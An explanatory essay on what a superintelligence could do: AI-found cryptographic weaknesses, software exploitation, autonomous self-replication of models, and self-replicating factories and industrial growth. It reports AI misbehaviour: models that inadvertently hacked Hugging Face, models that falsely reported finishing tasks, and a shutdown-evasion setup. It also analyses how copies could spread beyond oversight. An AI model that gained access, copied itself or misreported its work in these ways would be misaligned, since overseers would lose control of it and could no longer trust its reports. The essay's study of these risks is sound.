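The proof has no immediate practical use, since real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed. But it is strong evidence of what intelligence alone, in the strict sense, can do. With the published literature and computers, the agents solved a problem without experiments that human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

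OpenAI started the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and those rumours may also have helped. The programmer Simon Willison suggests that merely knowing an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to make a company spend millions looking for it. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had a similar advantage, because they knew a bomb was possible.

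### Breaking codes

Cryptography, the use of mathematics to keep data private and prove who sent it, depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying 61 by 53 is easy, but finding the two factors of the result, 3,233, takes longer. The difference becomes enormous with numbers of several hundred digits, and a widely used system called RSA relies on it.

A large quantum computer could break RSA, because it would use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster. The standards institute NIST has therefore been choosing "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics. A team that included researchers at Leiden University developed one candidate, HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a serious weakness.

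Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a cryptographic weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The one researcher working with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. Several copies of the model worked together. One gave up on the key idea too soon, and another found a way to make it work.

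The attack cuts HAWK's key strength, measured in bits, roughly in half. Each bit doubles the work needed to break the key, so halving the bits cuts the work by far more than half. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>. At a billion steps a second, that would take less than five minutes instead of about 585 years.

Nobody's messages were at risk, because HAWK was not in use and its larger versions were still impractical to attack. The designers could have restored its strength by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of its appeal. They withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

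Anthropic's second result was even less practical. It concerns AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data between two parties who share a key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer. Mythos made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker would first need the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than 90 times the age of the universe at a trillion messages a second.

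The AES result also shows that checking can be slow. Nobody can run the AES attack to see whether it recovers a key, as anyone can with the HAWK attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an idea that the model had found in a week. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in this field. A superintelligence that relied on its own checks would not have to wait for people, but those checks would have to be correct.

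In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys, which are numbers of about 309 digits. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that AI agents guided by human experts found them within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. More than ten years ago, standards bodies told people to stop using keys this short, so the results matter mainly for systems that nobody has updated. They do not by themselves break the longer keys that have replaced 1,024-bit ones.

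### Whether to slow the research

The next findings did concern cryptography in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies had been telling the US government since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the government asked them to pause this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, has disputed such accounts.

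On 2 December the NSA and two other government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

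Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts caution about publishing but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust today's systems because experts spent decades openly trying to break them. She also argues that discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown would not prevent adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without a similar financial interest would say the same about open testing.

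Her argument is stronger against a long halt than a short one. If rivals will eventually find the same weaknesses, stopping for years would mostly leave defenders ignorant of them. A delay of some months could still help if many users changed systems in that time. A finished attack could also be stolen, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China might do this. However, the government has now alerted laboratories around the world that there are weaknesses to find.

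Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that officials have not said which methods are affected, which leaves everyone else to guess. He fears a panicked upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could knock out important systems. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), other experts say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, but they still advise businesses to upgrade quickly.

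### Flaws in software

Most break-ins do not require new mathematics. Programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider read data or take control. Anthropic says Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried, including several major encryption libraries. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

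These abilities have already caused trouble outside tests. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. The incident is some evidence that a capable program can increase its own access without anyone intending it to.

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the places at risk. Some of these companies sell the defences they recommend, but the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had given the same timescale in a joint statement in June, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks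 on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. A software company can search its own code before releasing it, and its designers can explain what each part should do. If attackers later use a similar model, they will tend to find the same flaws, most of which the company will already have fixed. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the company removes 99% of them. An attacker needs only one of the remaining ten, but a good search has already missed them.

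Fixing bugs takes longer than finding them, however. Anthropic says that models already find bugs faster than people can check and fix them. A fix also protects only the machines whose owners install it, and a hospital can't always switch off its equipment to do so. A superintelligence working for the defenders could write the fixes in minutes and still have to wait for thousands of organisations to install them. A superintelligence that attacked first could benefit from that delay.

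### What no amount of intelligence can do

Mathematics limits what any program can do, including a superintelligent one. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A related theorem rules out a perfect detector of unwanted behaviour in software. These limits offer little protection in practice, though, because an attacker can succeed by finding a flaw in one program, without a method that works on all of them.

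Some codes are also provably unbreakable. In a one-time pad, the sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. Without the key, a six-letter scrambled word is as likely to mean "attack" as "defend", so even an infinitely intelligent reader learns only the message's length. Few people use one-time pads, because the two sides must first secretly share keys as long as their messages.

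Ordinary encryption has no such proof. It depends on functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Cryptography* describes their existence as an open problem. Cryptographers believe such functions exist mainly because many clever people have failed to break the candidates. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warns that AI might overturn the assumptions behind public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret key.

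That warning deserves more weight after HAWK, because experts' failure to break it for two years turned out to be poor evidence that it was strong. But the warning applies less to AES-style encryption, which doesn't need the special mathematical structure that public-key methods require. One-way functions may exist even if public-key encryption does not. In that case people could still keep secrets, but they would have to exchange keys some other way first.

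AlphaFold's success is only a partial guide to whether a superintelligence could break codes. Protein folding looked hopeless in the worst case, but evolution had kept proteins that fold easily. Cryptographers instead choose problems that they expect to be hard in nearly every case. They sometimes choose badly, but there may not always be a shortcut to find.

Without a shortcut, greater intelligence helps very little in breaking a cipher. AES-128 has 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys, and a billion computers that each tried a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all. A cleverer attacker could build faster computers, but would have to pay for the machines and the electricity. Even a shortcut can take a lot of computing power, as the companies' unpublished work apparently would.

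### Reaching the computer

An attacker can exploit a flaw only in a system they can reach. Reaching a computer with no network connection is much harder, and usually requires help from a person who can enter the building. To read encrypted messages, an attacker must also intercept or steal them. An attacker who recorded messages years ago can decrypt them if a method is found later, so switching to better encryption now does not protect those messages.

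This kind of access is easier to get than access to a government laboratory or an enrichment plant, because billions of devices are already online. A superintelligence could test an attack thousands of times on its own copy of a program before launching it. It could also steal money or passwords, which would give it further access, or install copies of itself on other machines.

The physical damage a superintelligence could do by hacking computers would depend on what those computers control. An attacker who breaks into a bank's network may be able to move money, and one who takes over a water treatment plant's computers may be able to shut the plant down. Breaking into a weapons laboratory's computers would yield drawings and test data, but not plutonium.

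## Programs that copy themselves

A program can't copy itself from information alone because, as Bostrom noted, each copy needs hardware to hold it. This physical requirement is less obvious than the need for plutonium in a nuclear weapon, which hacking a weapons laboratory can't produce.

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, and copying the file that stores them is the easy part of self-replication. The largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would fill 5,000 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could transfer in about 11 hours. The copied file does nothing until a computer runs it. People worry that an AI system could set up running copies of itself and keep them running without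 human help, which specialists call autonomous replication.

Besides the skill to install the software, an AI system that copies itself needs the model's files and computers powerful enough to run them. Someone has to pay for those computers, unless the system uses them without permission. The copies also have to keep running, which a technical fault, an unpaid bill or an alert administrator could prevent.

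### Testing the parts separately

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, contains 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks. They cover four abilities: obtaining a model's files, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running. The tests ran on closed systems, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

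Seven leading models took the tests. On 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, that fell to 9. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts meets it, and outside a test, the first failure might alert somebody before the model could try again.

The models did best when a task had a clear interface, such as renting a suitable machine on a cloud company's website. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the simulated identity check, which was like those banks use for new customers. They also struggled to obtain files with realistic protection and to set up copies that would keep running. Lack of ability may not explain every failure, since some models reported finishing tasks they had not started, and some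 refused to continue after identifying the setting as simulated.

The institute tested the parts of self-replication because a model that can't do every part probably can't copy itself. But a model that passed every test might still fail to combine the parts.

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The institute had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously.

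### The Fudan experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already announced that models could complete the whole process of copying themselves. In their first experiment, described in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), they told two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to replicate themselves on the computer they were using. Alibaba's model left a separate working copy in nine runs out of ten, and Meta's did so in five. In one failed run, the system switched itself off by shutting down a program it had identified as a possible obstacle, which was in fact its own model.

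In the second experiment, 32 models each had to install a copy of themselves on a separate virtual machine. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 succeeded at least once in ten runs. One of the 11, with only 14 billion parameters, was small enough to run on a fairly good personal computer. OpenAI and Google had rated the risk from their own, more capable models as low, but the Fudan team argues that the companies' tests failed to reveal what those models could do.

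Even so, the researchers in the Fudan experiments supplied most of what a real replicator would have to find for itself. The 2025 paper defines self-replication as making a copy on a device the system already "has access to". The researchers provided the model's files, a second machine with a data-centre chip, the login details and the instruction to make a copy. The models did have to work out the steps, and the researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list. But the models didn't have to pay for anything, and nobody was trying to stop them. The 2024 paper's example of a system avoiding shutdown also depended on added code that told the system to copy itself before it was shut down.

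The experiments therefore show that fairly weak models could install themselves once people had met the other conditions. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared the 2025 Fudan paper with RepliBench, found that they conflict, and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". Their review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. They also warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly. A fully realistic test of self-replication would mean releasing a self-copying program on the internet.

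### Newer models and cheaper machines

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems could not yet combine the necessary abilities over long periods in real settings. Tests since then have combined more of the steps. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models broke into test computers and installed working copies of a model there. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, though it was installing Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen rather than itself.

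Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, then investigated whether copies could run without data-centre chips in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, or about $825 in total. Each box had too little memory to hold the model alone. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, as Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word page would take about 17 minutes.

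In a separate test, a program started on one of eight simulated devices and had to spread to the others, installing a working model each time. GLM-5.2, a fairly large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step. It reached all eight devices in four out of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

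Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, said on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Nolan reports his reasons, which are that the researchers' own software started the programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. The researchers call the result an upper bound and say that a full "rogue replicator" doesn't exist yet. Kurtzer is right about what the experiment demonstrated, but his criticism has less force against the forecast, which depends on how fast small models have been improving. Even if the forecast comes true, it will only mean that small models can pass the same simplified test.

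### What a copy costs to run

A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone nearly fill five chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and companies usually install these chips in servers of eight, so one server per copy is a reasonable estimate.

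If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. A million dollars would keep four copies running for a year, or about 1,700 for a day. The table applies the same assumptions to a smaller model and to one as large as the biggest models may be.

| Parameters | Memory at one byte each | H200 chips | Cost per copy per year | Copies for $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
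| 70 billion | 70 GB | 1 | $26,000 | 38 |
| 671 billion | 671 GB | 8 | $210,000 | 4 |
| 5 trillion | 5,000 GB | 40 | $1,050,000 | just under 1 |

Actual prices vary a good deal, and halving the price would double the number of copies. Storing each parameter less precisely saves memory. In their 2024 experiments, Pan and colleagues ran two full-precision copies of models with about 70 billion parameters on a server with eight older data-centre chips. When they compressed the parameters to four bits each, mid-range graphics chips were enough.

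One loaded copy of a model can handle many tasks at once, so there can be more workers than copies. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem presumably did not need 10,000 sets of parameters. Each additional task still uses memory and computing time, so the number of chips limits the total amount of work.

### What greater intelligence would change

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so obtaining its files takes no special intelligence. A superintelligence's own files would probably be in its developer's data centres, and whether it could copy them elsewhere would depend on the security there. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, models struggled to get past the more realistic defences, though a superintelligence would presumably do better.

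Intelligence could help most with money. If a server costs $24 an hour, a copy that earned $48 an hour could pay for its own server and one for a second copy, which could then do the same. The copies would multiply until they ran out of paid work or available chips. This is unlikely with an ordinary open-weight model, because anyone can run the same model and offer the same work, and competition would push the pay down towards the cost of the chips. A superintelligence with skills that nobody else could sell would earn much more. It would still need customers and a way to receive payments. Every model failed the identity check that tested this in 2025, though newer models would probably do better.

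A superintelligence might also find ways to think as well with less hardware. If it could run on a tenth of the memory and computing power, the same chips would support ten times as many copies. Progress in small models makes such gains plausible. But nobody knows how small a superintelligence could be, and the models that can run on television boxes are far from superintelligent. So a small program that can copy itself is weak evidence that a superintelligence could spread the same way.

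Size also affects how easily people could stop the copies. The largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and switch them off. Small models spread over household devices would have no central off switch, so ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to prepare for a world where such replicators are "here to stay". They would spread slowly, though, with their numbers doubling every few days by Anthropic's estimate. At three days per doubling, one copy would become about a million in two months. If each copy needed 15 television boxes, they would by then occupy 15 million boxes, and growth would stop earlier if fewer were within reach.

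The number of chips in existence ultimately limits how many copies of a large model can run. A system that controlled a million H200s could run at most 25,000 copies of a model with 5 trillion parameters. It could raise that number by making the model more efficient, but after that it would need more chips, which take factories to make.

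## Self-replicating machines and factories

A superintelligence that was already using every chip it could reach would need more factories. The fastest way to get them would be to build factories that could build more factories, because their number could double repeatedly, as a population of bacteria does. Mathematicians showed in the 1940s that such machines are logically possible, but nobody has built one that works without a lot of outside help.

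### Von Neumann's constructor

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reviews an old argument that no machine can copy itself, and explains how the mathematician John von Neumann overcame it. The argument is that a machine needs a complete description of itself to make a copy. If that description is one of the machine's parts, it has to include a description of the description, and so on for ever.

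The design has three main parts. A constructor builds whatever its instructions specify, a tape holds the instructions, and a copier duplicates the tape. The tape describes the constructor and the copier but not itself. The machine first follows the tape to build a second constructor and copier. Its own copier then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the duplicate. This avoids the regress because the tape never has to contain a description of itself. Cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide.

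Von Neumann first imagined a robot in a "sea" of spare parts. The robot picks up a part, checks whether it is the one listed next on its instruction tape, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together. For a rigorous version, he replaced the sea with a grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes state depending on the states of its neighbours. He proved that a pattern on this grid can build a copy of itself.

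The proof does not explain where the parts come from. Von Neumann assumed a sea of finished parts. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. At the other extreme, a machine would copy itself from nothing, which no machine or animal can do. The engineering problem is how much of itself a machine can make from available materials.

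### Closure and the lunar factory

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system can supply. Even a small gap can limit growth. Suppose a 100-ton factory on the Moon can make 96% of itself by weight. Each copy then needs four tons from Earth. If rockets deliver 40 tons a year, the factories can add at most ten copies a year, however many already exist, so their number can't keep growing exponentially.

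In the summer of 1980 a NASA study tried to design a lunar factory without such a gap. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the result. A 100-ton "seed" would land and unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would dig up lunar soil and melt some of it with focused sunlight to make a floor. A chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would make parts from them and assemble the parts. A roof of solar cells would supply 1.7 megawatts.

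The factory was supposed to copy itself in a year. Ten doublings would multiply it about a thousandfold and give it nearly two gigawatts of power, as much as a large power station. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 100-ton plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while one that doubled every year could multiply for ten years and finish the job in about six more.

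But the one-year replication time was an assumption the team took from earlier studies and public discussion, rather than a figure calculated from the speed of the machines. The team chose the 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly have landed that much.

Earlier designs had reached at most 90% to 96% closure of materials. The 1980 team aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy. It achieved this for materials, on paper, by avoiding many of the rarer elements. It offered only a plausibility argument for parts. A proof would have needed a list of everything in the factory, down to the screws, and evidence that the factory could make each item in time. The team did not require complete closure of information, so people on Earth could still send instructions.

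The chip plant is the least believable part of the design. Its estimated mass was seven tons, whereas a leading chip factory today costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on specialised machines and very pure chemicals from suppliers around the world. A space factory design from the National Space Society allows for such difficulties. The factory would build solar power satellites from about 90% lunar material and get the rest from Earth, because the Moon lacks some materials and some components are too hard to make in space.

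Closure can also increase over time. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines could not copy themselves and would rely on operators on Earth. Each generation would make a larger share of the next, until the industry needed nothing from outside.

On Earth, the best-known attempt is RepRap, a 3D printer that the British engineer Adrian Bowyer started developing in 2005. It prints many of the plastic parts for another RepRap, and within a few years enthusiasts had built thousands. The early models could print about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Their owners still had to buy the motors, electronics and plastic, and assemble everything by hand. The share of parts printed therefore overstates how close RepRap is to copying itself, because the parts it can't print are much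 harder to make than the ones it can.

### The whole economy as the replicator

Closure is easier for a larger system. A printer can't make a motor, but a motor factory can, and the world economy as a whole makes every machine it uses. People who now write about self-replicating industry mostly have this larger system in mind. Mines, steelworks, chip plants and robot factories would together produce more of each, and no single robot would have to copy itself.

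The economy already makes its own machines and factories, but slowly, because it also needs workers. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that the need for workers has always been the main limit on production, because however cheap machines become, nobody can manufacture more people to run them. If AI could do all the thinking and control robots that did all the physical work, factories could make workers too. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research.

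Binder assumes no new technology and AI only about as capable as a skilled employee, which is much less than a superintelligence. But the argument does require access on an enormous scale, because somebody has to let the AI run the mines and factories.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, divides the process into three stages in its rough research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). It expects physical production to speed up later than AI research, and more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system straight away, but making millions of robots takes years.

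In the first stage, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching through a phone camera and telling each person what to do next. Forethought estimates that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. The number of people doing manual work might also double once AI had taken over office jobs. Multiplying these gains gives roughly ten times today's output. The productivity figures come from comparing average workers and firms with the best ones. They probably overstate the gain, because some firms do well through a good location or a strong brand that others can't copy.

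In the second stage robots replace the workers, and Forethought estimates in two ways how fast the robots could multiply. American manufacturers produce about half as much value in a year as their buildings and equipment are worth, so replicating those buildings and equipment would take about two years, or perhaps one with better management by AI. The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. That is too optimistic, because the robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, and doubling the number of robots eventually means doubling the number of factories. After adjusting for this and for cheaper design and management, Forethought again arrives at about a year.

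Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. In most industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times, and Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take a year and a half in total, and so on, until the doubling time reached zero after six years. That is impossible, so a physical limit must stop the acceleration before then.

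The third stage is nanotechnology, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Forethought bases its upper limit on speed on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it sets the limit at a doubling time of days or weeks. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a rat has poor closure. It can't make its food from air, soil and sunlight, so it relies on plants to do most of the chemistry first.

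### Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling

Binder's four-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses input-output tables, in which a government records what each industry buys from every other. The American tables cover about 400 industries. An entry might show how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

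A made-up economy with only one industry shows how the method works. Its maximum growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) / k

where a is the share of output that the industry uses up as materials and energy, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the value of the equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output. Suppose a is 0.4, d is 0.1 and k is 0.8. Half the output is then available for expansion, and g is 0.5 divided by 0.8, or about 0.63 per year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by g, which comes to 1.1 years.

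With 400 industries, the calculation also involves finding the mix that grows fastest. Von Neumann worked out how to do this too. The table shows Binder's growth rates as doubling times, and each row adds an obstacle to those in the rows above. The right-hand column assumes that plants run day and night, stopping only for a realistic amount of maintenance.

| Assumption | Years to double, today's hours | Years to double, day and night |
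|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining costs more and industry replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The American economy now takes decades to double, mostly because it reinvests a smaller share of its output than self-replicating factories could. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and building many more factories would be pointless without people to work in them.

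### The first doubling

The yearly figure applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, and today's economy is far from it. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. Making more machines takes machine tools, which are in short supply.

Binder therefore expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years, and the second about two more. Energy is a good measure of the whole economy because every industry uses it. Its supply is also slow to expand, since power stations are expensive and already make up a large part of the economy. Machinery production, however, could double within months because it starts so small.

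A much smaller starting investment would delay the growth of automated industry by less than a decade. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of national income into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of income, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1%, or around $30 billion a year in the United States. A superintelligence might conceivably earn $30 billion a year online, but it would have to buy land, machines and power from people for most of those twelve years.

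Choosing production methods better suited to an automated economy could make later growth faster. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models an economy that can use any technique American industry uses now or has used since 1947. It could drop offices and canteens, build equipment to last a few years instead of thirty, and return to old steelmaking methods that needed more workers but fewer machines. With these changes, the central estimate is that the economy would double every four to eight months.

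### Energy payback time

The last part of the series is not limited to existing techniques and covers how fast energy production could grow with decades of engineering progress. The important quantity is energy payback time, the time a source takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it.

Binder gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. In ten days it produces enough energy to make another panel. If all the energy goes into new panels, capacity grows continuously at 10% a day and doubles in about 6.9 days (ln 2 / 0.1). This is less than ten days because the new panels also produce energy for making more.

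Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to build them, partly because manufacturers make them to last 25 years. A fast-growing economy could use less durable ones. With help from an AI model, Binder designed a plastic film that would roll out over the ground, weigh about 100 grams per square metre and last one year. Including batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days.

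That would again allow a doubling in about a week, if nothing else took energy or time. The energy needed to build the mines, smelters and factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and construction and processing delays raise it to 16. Other versions of the system have doubling times of 9 to 23 days. Slow transport between factories could lengthen the doubling time to about a month.

These are limits on how fast the energy supply could grow, and the rest of the economy may grow more slowly. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains. Parts of the design are also unproven. It relies on a kind of solar cell that no company yet makes in large quantities, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. A thinner solar panel is easy to specify,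 but it has to be tested outdoors to find out how long it lasts.

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* makes the opposite objection, that even a payback time of a year is not a physical limit, since duckweed can double in a day or two. Duckweed grows on sunlight and simple nutrients, so it has much better closure than a rat. But it only makes more duckweed, not the electricity and steel that an industrial economy needs.

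Growth at this speed could not last long. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and covering all of its land with these panels would supply about 6,000. Growing from 18 to 6,000 terawatts takes fewer than nine doublings, or less than five months at 16 days each. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run short after two or three doublings, although manufacturers could extract iodine from seawater and might design a panel without caesium.

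Further growth would have to take place in space. In the most extreme version of this argument, Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking the planet Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun, and using the power to launch self-copying probes to other galaxies. A probe in another galaxy couldn't order the parts it can't make, as a factory on Earth can, so it would need the complete closure that NASA's team achieved only on paper, and in a much smaller machine.

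### Labour, sites and delays

Binder's results depend on AI and robots doing every necessary job, but surprisingly little on their price. If robots cost ten times as much as he assumes and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, the doubling time at today's hours would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1.

A job that robots can't do at all is a bigger obstacle. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could switch to that task. This argument holds for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but it is weaker if the remaining task is tuning a chipmaking machine, which few people can do and which takes years of practice.

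The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that when tasks depend on one another, the ones that improve slowest, or "weak links", limit total output. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even though the machines already in use would have kept improving. They therefore expect automation to speed up growth only slowly. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump in growth while automation is partial. It doesn't contradict Binder's calculation, which starts from the point where no weak links remain.

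New factories also need land, power, water and permission to build. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years. Binder's faster estimates assume the shortest building times anyone has demonstrated and no regulatory delays.

Delays matter more as everything else gets faster. Suppose an economy would double every month if new factories worked as soon as they were paid for. If each factory took six months to build, the economy would instead double about every three and a half months. Doubling the machines' productivity would shorten this to about two and a half months, rather than halving it. A superintelligence could design better machines and schedule the work perfectly, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set.

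### Mines, chips and wear

Metal ores are not very scarce. Mining accounts for about 1% of economic output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth very much. Copper is among the more difficult cases. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and now dig ore with about 0.5%. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it may take a hundred times as much energy or more. An economy ten times the present size would be getting close to that point. But aluminium is far more abundant and can replace copper in most electrical uses.

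Oil would run short much sooner, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what is left. Coal would last, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar or nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030 would double in about a year and a half, compared with ten or eleven months for one that could keep using fossil fuels at today's cost.

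Chip factories are a more worrying bottleneck. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that advanced chip production would be the hardest thing to double every year. Binder, who had not yet studied the question in detail, replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long delays by starting more factories at once.

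An input's small share of the cost is weak evidence that its supply can grow quickly. Input-output tables record what each industry paid for its supplies, but not whether a supplier could double its deliveries within a year if the price rose. The best chips depend on a few extremely complicated machines, and spending more money may not be enough to get more of them quickly. Binder's argument is stronger for older kinds of chip, which many more factories can make, provided AI can run on them efficiently enough.

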